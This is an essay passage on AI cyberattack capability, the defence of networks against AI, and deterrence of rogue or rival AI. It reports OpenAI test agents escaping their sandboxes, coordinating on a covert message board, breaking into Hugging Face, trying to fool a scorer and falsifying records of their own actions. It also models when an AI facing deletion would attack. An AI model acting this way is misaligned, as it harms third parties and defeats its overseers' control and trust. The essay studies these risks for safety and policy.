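The most useful measurements of AI attack capability come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, often before their release. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes The Last Ones, a simulated company network that AISI built with about 20 computers in four subnetworks. The attacker starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

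Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview soon finished in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The newer version also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. No model had previously completed Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment.

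Neither network had security staff or defensive software, and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had gained access to them.

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. This time it did not plant a route for the attacker to find. It also added automatic defences, including endpoint protection software, which watches for and blocks suspicious activity on individual computers. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had done so. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*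 that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that an unrelated fault did not cut short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. An attacker with a modest budget could afford a hundred attempts, which would total $16,800 at the typical cost.

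Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. AISI had disabled the safeguards that make the public models refuse to help with attacks, and had switched off a Windows protection that worked badly in the simulation. A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than the testers intended. Most importantly, no human or AI team was there to respond to the intrusion. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because it thinks the models can probably do more than it saw, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

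Zero Energy shows that strong access controls and automatic filters do not stop the strongest attackers of late 2026. It doesn't test LeCun's claim, because that would require an AI defender with resources similar to the attacker's, watching the network and free to respond. Two other tests hint at how such a contest might go. The AI security company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of its network attack simulations but in only 52% of its tests of avoiding detection. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 51% on the detection tests, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, so the newer model was better at attacking but hardly better at avoiding detection. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

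An alert defender might exploit that weakness, but AI models have not been very good at detecting attacks. Security Today (2026) reports a test by the security company Simbian in which 11 language models searched realistic computer logs for signs of an attack. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, found 46% of the evidence on average. Simbian has a commercial interest in this subject, and the test dates from April, before several stronger models appeared. Comparing 46% with 52% would not predict a winner, because the two tests measured different things, but both figures suggest that detection is less one-sided than breaking in.

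Any such result may go out of date quickly, because a network that withstands current models may not withstand those released months later. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

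### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by running commands and reading the results. No person ordered the attack, so it is closer to rogue AI than to an attack by a rival AI force, although the agents were trying to pass a test, not to take over anything larger.

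The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, some of which may have had no solution. OpenAI ran the agents with reduced safeguards to measure their full ability. It put each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep it from reaching the internet or the other agents.

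The sandboxes all fetched software from the same internal service. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task used that service to leave a message where other agents could find it, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined in. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later investigated at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

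The agents divided up the work, and one issued hundreds of assignments to the others. It also assigned recruiters, which persuaded agents with little budget left to join experiments that might help the rest, at the risk of failing their own tasks. Most of the agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

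Each sandbox's walls may have been sound, but all the sandboxes relied on the same service, and flaws in that service let the agents reach each other and then the internet. Three AI monitors built on one model have the same kind of shared dependency. OpenAI's technical report therefore recommends several overlapping controls that do not depend on one another.

The agents had already worked out how to forge the correct answers, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they looked for ways to fool it. Hugging Face thought they had broken in to steal the solutions (Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and found that most were more interested in learning how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check, so the attack did not improve their scores.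 Like Russell's coffee robot, the agents did harm while pursuing an ordinary goal. Some agents refused to take part because they considered the attack wrong.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, using previously unknown flaws and login credentials they had found exposed on the internet. They also copied four private collections of code, as OpenAI sets out in its technical report. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets.

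According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and this system connected the signals that revealed the break-in. Other AI agents then analysed a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions and worked out which credentials the attackers had touched and which actions were decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

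The investigators had first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work. Analysing an attack required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the safeguards could not distinguish the investigators from attackers. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Barten and Martin had expected a law-abiding protector to be at a disadvantage against an AI that ignores the rules. In this case, safeguards meant to hinder attackers hindered the defenders, while the attacking agents ran without them.

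Hugging Face's staff fixed the flaws that had let the attackers in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Repairing a flaw or cancelling a password shuts out every agent that depends on it, so the staff did not have to defeat 700 agents one at a time. This is one way a network defender can escape Lanchester's arithmetic.

Wijk and colleagues found that activity against Hugging Face had already dropped sharply on 12 July, when many of the agents, including all the central coordinators they identified, reached the end of their runs. The remaining agents were also finding little that helped them with the scorer. The defenders therefore cannot take full credit for driving the agents off, and a more persistent attacker might have been much harder to remove. Hugging Face's response also appears to have been slow at first. The attackers spread through its systems over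 a weekend, and the company has since arranged for serious alerts to reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

### The alarms at OpenAI

OpenAI took longer to understand what its own agents were doing. Agents had left messages for each other during training as early as May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents that were using the shared service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. The staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had crashed the service, OpenAI took it offline and later rebuilt it, which happened to erase the agents' message board. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new board running the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

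Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July, after the agents had also gained control of part of its own research network. The following day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials. OpenAI stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and began rebuilding the affected systems. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the experimental model.

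OpenAI uses AI monitors in many other jobs to read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, but it had not applied them to these tests. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, since the company improved its monitoring after studying this attack. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The trials were small and the falsification was aimed at the scorer, not at people, but a monitor that reads such records could be misled too.

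The failure on 27 June was different because the tool, which could only warn, raised the alarm and people decided to carry on. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot rule out the most severe type of alert within 30 minutes, and it intends eventually to let software shut down dangerous runs by itself. There is a good case for automatic shutdown, since these agents posted more than a thousand messages in their first few hours, but it requires trusting the software not to shut down the wrong thing.

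### Giving defenders the stronger model first

When a new model is unusually good at hacking, some AI companies now offer it first to selected organisations, so that they can look for flaws in their own systems and repair them before attackers have anything as capable.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a limited group of partners in critical industries in April 2026. In May, OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5, at first only to security professionals, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. In September, it limited access to the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) reports that the model had found and used two previously unknown flaws during a test based on 20 other serious ones. OpenAI's Daybreak programme is meant to give approved defenders access with looser safeguards.

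The policy depends on keeping the same abilities from everybody else. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still succeeded, so an attacker who can keep trying may get through, although OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts those that look risky.

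Anybody who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so restrictions on closed models can keep their hacking abilities from attackers only until open models catch up. AISI found that the best open models in mid-2026 matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months earlier through most of 2025. At the newer rate, an open model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, though AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat such a large jump. The open model it rated highest was GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate the attack. Keeping such models from attackers would therefore also take them from defenders outside the early-access programmes.

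A few months' warning is useful only if people repair their systems in that time. Two British government pilots used advanced AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. AISI spent two weeks using AI models to search its own cloud systems and reports that it found and fixed several real problems. These counts do not show whether patching kept pace with discovery, because they leave out the flaws still waiting for repair.

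The time organisations take to install patches is more worrying. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* quotes an ARPA-H official as saying that health care organisations take an average of 491 days to patch a flaw, while other sectors take 60 to 90. An organisation that needs 90 days could just finish within a four-month head start if it learned of the flaw at the beginning, but the average health care organisation would finish about a year late. Haigh now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours, not days. AI can write a patch in 45 minutes, but somebody still has to check that the patch won't break a hospital's equipment, and then install it.

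Publishing a patch can temporarily increase the danger to people who are slow to install it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to locate the flaw.

The Jakarta Post reports that hackers using AI have recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. According to Engadget, some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after one such attack. If people directed these attacks, the attacks resemble the work of a rival AI force more than the Hugging Face attack does.

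### Software can be restored

Hugging Face recovered because its staff could rebuild damaged machines and issue new passwords. A network's owners can often undo much of the damage after a successful attack, whereas death from an infection is permanent. Some losses from network attacks are permanent too, since a company cannot recall stolen data, and an attack that shuts down a hospital or a power station can kill people.

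Defenders can also copy a software patch to a million computers at almost no cost, which they cannot do with a vaccine or a missile interceptor. The $152 figure that made AI defenders look economical in DARPA's contest is therefore little help in estimating the cost of defending a city.

Evidence is harder to obtain outside computing. AISI could let two models attack Zero Energy 23 times, find a mistake in its set-up and plan a corrected version. Researchers cannot repeatedly release a pathogen in a real city to measure how often a protective system detects it. AISI says its hacking results support no conclusions about other abilities, so a model that takes over every simulated network might be poor at designing a disease or stopping one. Designers of a protective system against biological or physical attack would have to rely much more on simulations and partial exercises, and they might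 discover a mistake like the one in Zero Energy only during a real attack.

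## Whether an AI system can be deterred

A protector may never have to fight if its opponent expects to lose and therefore does not attack. The reference article *Deterrence theory* describes two strategies as the most prominent ways to discourage an attack. Deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to succeed, as a thick vault door does with a bank robbery. Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm the attacker in return, as the law does by threatening robbers with prison.

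The political scientist Glenn Snyder drew the distinction around 1960, when Western governments were debating whether their armies had to be able to stop a Soviet invasion of Europe or whether the threat of nuclear retaliation was enough. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a deterrent threat also contains a promise. A guard who threatens to shoot an intruder for taking another step has to convince the intruder that standing still is safe, because otherwise the intruder has no reason to stop.

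Zador's reply to Russell used both kinds of deterrence. His claim that people would retaliate against a coffee robot that killed somebody relied on punishment, while his protector robots, which would stop the killing, were a form of denial. Punishment has little effect on this robot, because its only goal is to deliver the coffee and it loses nothing if people destroy it afterwards. Denial also has an advantage over punishment against any opponent, because a protector may still defeat an attack it failed to deter, which a threat of revenge cannot do.

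### When an attack pays

Let *p* now stand for the chance that an AI's attack succeeds. The AI gains *G* if it wins and loses *L* if it fails, and *S* is the value to it of staying peaceful. On average, an attack is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is more than *S* when:

*p* > (*S* + *L*)/(*G* + *L*)

Suppose *G* is 100, *L* is 50 and *S* is 20, in units of value to the AI. The threshold is then 70/150, so the AI gains by attacking only if its chance of success is above 47%. If people raise the loss from a failed attack to 200, the threshold rises to 73%.

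An AI with a 60% chance of success would attack at the original values. Its owners could build enough protectors to push that chance below 47%. They could also double the loss from failure to 100 or the value of staying peaceful to 40. Either change would raise the threshold for attacking to 60%. Owners could make peace more attractive without any weapons, for example by promising to store a copy of an old AI instead of deleting it. LeCun and Zador did not discuss this option.

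Russell's coffee robot fits the same formula, with *G* at 1 and *L* at 0. If there is a 1% chance that the human will switch the robot off, *S* is 0.99, and the robot gains by attacking only if its chance of success is above 99%. Zador's protectors would therefore have to stop only slightly more than one attack in a hundred to deter it. If the chance of being switched off were 80%, they would have to stop more than 80 in a hundred. Protectors that can deter an AI that expects people to leave it alone can fail to deter one that expects them to shut it down.

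An opposing AI acts on its own estimate of *p*, so a strong protector does not deter an opponent that underestimates its strength. This gives owners a reason to display their defences. However, *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, warns that developers already train AI systems on the practices people use to detect malicious behaviour. The paper compares this to giving an adversary one's war plans. Owners might avoid the problem by publishing how often a defence wins but not how it works, though a suspicious opponent may not believe them.

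### An AI that expects to be deleted

If an AI expects its makers to delete it anyway, staying peaceful may be as bad for it as a failed attack. With *S* at −50 and *L* at 50, the threshold falls to zero, so an attack is worthwhile for the AI if it has any chance of success. Better protectors can still defeat this AI, but they cannot deter it unless they reduce that chance to zero.

Punishment could restore some deterrence if people could threaten something much worse than deletion. With *L* at 200, the threshold would be 50% again. It is hard to say what that punishment would be, and if an AI could suffer, it would also be hard to justify. Cancelling the deletion is simpler, and it returns *S* to 20 and the threshold to 47%.

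In a 2025 interview with the philosopher Toby Ord, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggested that a misaligned AI might have to "go rogue as soon as it has any chance", because companies replace their models so quickly. Its successors would be more powerful and might have different goals. People had often assumed that such an AI would wait until it was sure to win, perhaps until somebody put it in charge of the military. Ord agreed that this older argument assumed the AI could wait a long time and remain the same coherent entity. A model like GPT-4.5, which its makers might scrap after a few months, would have only a short time to act, if it was misaligned and could form such a plan at all.

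Suppose an AI has only a 10% chance of surviving until next year, but if it survives, its attack would have a 90% chance of success. Waiting therefore gives it a 9% chance of winning. If deletion and a failed attack are equally bad for the AI, it should attack now if its present chance is higher than that. An AI that was certain to survive the year would wait unless its present chance was above 90%.

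Frequent replacement should therefore lead misaligned AI systems to attack earlier and with worse odds. This is partly good, because a weak attack is easier to defeat and may serve as a warning. Wiblin thought attitudes could change a great deal if people shut down an AI that had a one-in-10,000 chance of success and then read its logged reasoning. Ord was less confident, because he thought people might find a clumsy attempt cute, like a toddler's attempt at deception, or conclude after handling one well that their defences always work. He also suggested that an AI with two weeks left might settle for taking over its laboratory for that time and giving itself a higher reward.

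An AI could wait to attack if its goals would survive its own deletion. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) raises the possibility that a scheming model, one that hides its real aims, could preserve its objectives in its successor. This makes deterrence hard to recognise from outside, because an AI that has given up on attacking behaves just like one waiting for better odds.

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the agents with little budget left were in a position somewhat like that of an AI facing deletion. Such an agent has little chance of finishing its own task, so it gives up little by joining a risky experiment that might help the others. The comparison is only suggestive, since nobody had threatened these agents.

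### Threatening a rogue AI

Generous and colleagues doubt that deterrence would work against a powerful rogue AI. They argue that deterrence requires an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh consequences and change its behaviour to avoid punishment, and that an uncontrolled, self-preserving AI is unlikely to have these incentives. Once such an AI can copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy, economic sanctions, legal liability and even physical force may have no effect.

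Getting an AI to notice a threat is probably the easy part of deterring it, since an AI capable of threatening humanity should notice threats at least as well as a human leader. But it may respond by attacking whatever would carry out the threat. The July agents expected a scorer to check their methods, and this led them to try to fool it instead of behaving honestly.

The claim that a rogue AI has nothing to lose is also doubtful, because Generous and colleagues describe the AI as self-preserving. Such an AI can lose its existence, even if it values survival only as a means to something else. Copies weaken this deterrence, though, because an AI running on a thousand computers loses little when people destroy one of them. If the AI loses nothing by failing and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold drops from 47% to 20%.

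Retaliation is the weakest part of deterring a rogue AI. To punish it, people would have to find most of its copies, and if they could do that, they would presumably destroy the copies at once instead of waiting for an attack. The threat therefore lacks what Schelling thought it needed, a promise that the target will be safe as long as it behaves. Few people would want to make that promise to a rogue AI, and it would have little reason to believe them.

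People are in a better position to deter a misaligned AI that has not yet escaped. They control the computers it runs on, so they can both punish it and offer it something. But they may not know that it is misaligned, and if they found out, they would usually retrain or delete it, which might make it attack.

Denial is the only kind of deterrence with much chance of working against an AI already at large. Generous and colleagues recommend measures that fit this approach, although they do not present them as deterrence. They want disciplined monitoring, including a computer, isolated from all networks, that researchers could use to study rogue AI in realistic conditions. They also want more secrecy about defences, and emergency teams with resources in place before an AI escapes.

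Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers the need for defence against other AI systems the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, although he warns that it must not become an excuse for recklessness (quoted in Willison, 2026). One drawback of quick training that he does not mention in the passage is that each new generation of protectors gives companies a reason to retire older models, so any misaligned model among the older ones has less reason to wait before acting.

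### Threatening the people who command an AI

A rival AI force is easier to deter because people command it. Its leaders can understand a threat, they have cities and lives to lose, and their opponents know where to find them. The AI itself doesn't need to fear the threat, as long as it obeys leaders who do. Generous and colleagues think deterrence could still work in some of these cases, but they describe several ways AI could undermine it.

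One problem is that weapons take a long time to build. Work on the first of the US Navy's Columbia-class submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy expects to use them until late in the century. If an enemy's AI found a way to disable the submarines, their builders could not redesign them in time. Generous and colleagues propose keeping many different means of retaliation ready, so that one discovery would not defeat them all, though they admit that this could start a destabilising arms race.

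Punishment also requires the victim to know who attacked. Satellites can detect a missile launch, and nuclear forensics can help trace a bomb. A sophisticated cyberattack or a slow-acting biological weapon may leave no comparable evidence, and an attacker could use AI to spread false clues. If an attacker expects a one-in-four chance of being identified by the victim, a threatened loss of 200 becomes an expected loss of 50, which lowers the threshold from 73% back to 47%.

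When Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in, it did not know who was responsible, and a government in its position would not have known whom to punish. Denial doesn't have this problem, because a software patch or a vaccine works no matter who the attacker is.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. This plan, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is the best-known one for deterring states, and it involves no protective AI. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

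They argue that no major power could safely ignore a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. If the rival kept control of the machine, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, the machine might threaten everyone. Other states would have reason to intervene either way. They might begin with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb the project's data centres. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025), adds the energy infrastructure that AI training needs to the list of physical targets.

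The name MAIM alludes to mutually assured destruction (MAD), in which each Cold War superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. MAD is deterrence by punishment, whereas MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial, because the racing state would lose its project and not its cities. A threat to disable a data centre is easier to believe than a threat to start a nuclear war. The attack on the data centre also has to come before the rival has attacked anyone, which is why Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, describe it as preventive sabotage.

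Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a payoff table that helps show what such a threat could achieve. People who favour racing assume that two states each get 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both do better if neither races than if both do.

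Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these numbers make racing look too good. They lower the payoff to 1 when both states race, because haste raises the risk of catastrophe, and to 3 when only one races, because the winner may not get far enough ahead to dominate. Its rival might steal the model, for example. Only the order of the figures matters. With these payoffs, a state gains nothing by racing if the other does not. A credible threat of sabotage would push the payoff from racing alone below 3, so holding back would be clearly better in that case. According to the table, a state that was certain its rival would race would still get more by racing too, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are not sure it should. Sabotage would give that state a third option.

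### Would sabotage work?

The threat of sabotage can deter an AI project only if rivals can find the project. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis starts from Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier proposal for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. He says its key assumption, which MAIM shares, is that there is some level of AI progress that states can detect and interrupt, and that interrupting it there would prevent smarter-than-human systems. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* objects that states may not be able to observe one another's progress well enough.

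False alarms are a problem even for good spies. Suppose one in ten large AI projects is a genuine bid for superintelligence, and spies recognise 90% of the genuine bids but wrongly flag 20% of the other projects. Among 100 projects, they would flag 9 genuine bids and 18 harmless projects, so two-thirds of the resulting attacks would hit harmless projects. They would also miss one genuine bid. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever genuine bids are rare.

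Detection may become harder over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better algorithms and chips, and methods of training one AI across many sites, could eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. They therefore expect MAIM to slow AI progress for a while at most. That delay could still be valuable if people used it to make AI safer.

States also need to agree on what would trigger an attack, but AI systems improve gradually, and there may be no obvious point at which a project becomes intolerable. Generous and colleagues note that nobody knows how much escalation would follow an attack on AI infrastructure, or whether companies and scientists would be legal targets in wartime. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that deterrence works only if the leaders on each side already believe that the other takes the danger seriously enough to act. They cite a saying associated with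 the Cuban missile crisis, that there is always someone who "doesn't get the word".

The risk of escalation depends partly on how well each side defends its computers. A leading project could use large numbers of AI systems to find and repair its own security flaws, and better surveillance could keep out human saboteurs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that states have so far carried out few very damaging cyberattacks, even during wars. They warn that if cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, MAIM's threat would depend entirely on missiles. A state might then fire missiles at the wrong data centre because its rival had started to hide its work, and the conflict could become nuclear. A perfect protector would therefore make MAIM more dangerous by removing the less violent options.

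This does not lead Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum to reject deterrence, because a race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and they cannot say which risk is greater. They are also undecided about misalignment. States that want to restrain their rivals may train AI systems to seek power over those rivals, but a slower pace would give researchers more time to learn how to control such systems.

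Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated some of these difficulties. They recommended telling rivals clearly how a conflict would escalate, putting data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and letting rivals see some of what happens inside the data centres. This openness would reduce false alarms, although governments may be reluctant to show rivals facilities they are threatening to attack.

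In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to several critics and emphasise the danger of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors with broad freedom and little human oversight. They argue that no state may be able to control the result, so even the racing state's allies would be gravely concerned. This danger is more specific than superintelligence in general, but drawing a line is still hard, because human oversight can shrink by small steps and spies would have to judge from outside how much was left.

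Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Delaney and Abecassis doubt that powerful states would have the foresight to consider such aggressive measures. In the essay, Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they expect national security officials to understand the stakes. They may be right, but officials might recognise the danger only when a rival is close to success. Those officials might still order an attack, but the rival would not have known in time that it should hold back.

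The claim for MAIM has also become more modest. The original paper presented it as the situation the major powers are already in. The later essay says that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right stabilising measures could turn this impulse into a system of deterrence. The later claim is easier to defend, because wanting to sabotage a rival does not by itself produce a stable peace.

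### Surviving instead of sabotaging

Two of the three RAND researchers who commented on MAIM in 2025 have since helped to develop alternatives. One of them is Michael Mazarr, whose *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Assurance supplies the promise that Schelling thought every threat needed. A government that expects a rival's superintelligence to destroy or subjugate it is in much the same position as an AI awaiting deletion, and may think even a desperate act of sabotage worthwhile. It has more to lose by attacking if it has good reason to think it will survive in second place.

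In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), David Frelinger and Karl Mueller propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient in order to deter conflict without disrupting American technological progress. Their plan was inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Riding out an attack means surviving it and continuing to function. If a country could quickly restore its AI services after sabotage, a rival would gain less by sabotaging them.

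A protector could add resilience by guarding data centres and repairing damage. But resilience conflicts with MAIM, which requires AI projects to remain vulnerable. If rival governments all made their own projects hard to sabotage while relying on the threat to sabotage each other's, that threat would weaken.

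## How protective AI forces could set off the war they are meant to prevent

When a government builds a protective AI, its neighbours have to guess why. If they guess wrong, they may attack a country that meant them no harm. This danger arises mainly between rival AI forces, because the people who command them can become frightened. A version of it also exists between people and a misaligned AI.

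### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the measures one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that governments can seldom protect themselves without threatening others, whereas people can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone except burglars. Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but a navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany started to build a strong navy, the British saw a weapon aimed at them. Jervis thinks they were right, but adds that they often overlooked what their own fleet could do to German trade and colonies.

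The offence-defence balance partly determines how bad the dilemma gets. If defence has the advantage, a state can answer a neighbour's extra dollar of weapons with less than a dollar of its own. The neighbour's reply is smaller still, so the arms race gradually ends. If attack has the advantage, each reply is larger than the last, and in a crisis whoever attacks first may win outright.

The risk of war also depends on whether anyone can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Forts worry a neighbour less because they can't be used to invade it. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga, who took part in the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought the distinction hopeless, because a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis accepts that almost no weapon is useful only for attack, but he thinks some weapons and other measures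 are useful almost only for defence, such as fixed guns, warning systems and Russia's choice of a different railway gauge. Weapons that cannot move are defensive, and weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive.

A protector does badly by these standards. Its owners can run copies of it wherever there are suitable computers, and many of the methods it must master depend on surprise. Zador wanted his protector robots to be at least as well armed as the robots they guarded against, and the symmetry thesis implies they would need much the same skills. A protector that can find a flaw in its own country's power grid can also find that flaw in a neighbour's grid. Only its instructions make it a protector, and the neighbours cannot inspect them. Even if its owners published them, other countries could not be sure the same instructions would still apply a week later.

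The neighbours also lose their warning time. Jervis points out that when offensive weapons look different from defensive ones, an aggressor has to build them before it can attack, which nearly always gives others enough time to notice and prepare. The owners of a protective AI, however, might be able to turn it on a neighbour by rewriting its instructions in an afternoon.

Governments that cannot judge each other by the kind of weapons they buy can still learn something from how many they buy, but AI makes this harder too. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that nobody can count AI systems the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what AI can do are imprecise and often wrong. So two governments could go to war, each expecting to win. In the strategic stability article *Artificial Intelligence*, James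 Johnson expects a state's beliefs about what an AI does to matter as much as what the AI can actually do.

A protector that could only defend might still frighten people. In 1936, according to Churchill, the German foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border and France could no longer get in, the countries of Central Europe would start to feel very differently about their foreign policies. The forts would free Germany to act elsewhere. Jervis sees the same danger in nuclear strategy. Fear of retaliation restrains each nuclear power, so a country that could shield its cities would be much freer to attack. For this reason, some arms controllers opposed missile defences around cities but favoured them around missile silos.

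A protective AI system able to stop every incoming missile would therefore be one of the most alarming things a country could build, even if it sincerely meant the system for defence. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts think AI could make such a shield possible, or could find the submarines and mobile launchers that a country keeps for retaliation. But the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

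Leaders' beliefs about the balance between attack and defence can be enough to cause trouble, even when they are wrong. Jervis thinks peaceful states are worst off when attack has the advantage and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, because they then have to behave like aggressors to survive. Europe came close to this before 1914, mostly because its leaders believed attack had the advantage. They expected a short war that the first mover would win, but trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. If they had known, Jervis writes, each side would have rushed for its own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. Today's leaders have little better to go on than guesses about the balance, such as Barten and Martin's.

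A protector programme could also help start an AI race. The best protector probably needs the best available model, so from abroad a serious defence effort looks much like a bid for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing towards superintelligence, and they warn that American talk of a race could push it into one. Such a race could end with a rival in the lead, with a war, or with machines that nobody controls because developers neglected safety in their hurry. In that last case, the protectors might also be unsafe, because they would have been built in the same hurry.

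### Striking first out of fear

Two sides can go to war even if both would rather not. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition), Schelling considered a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same.

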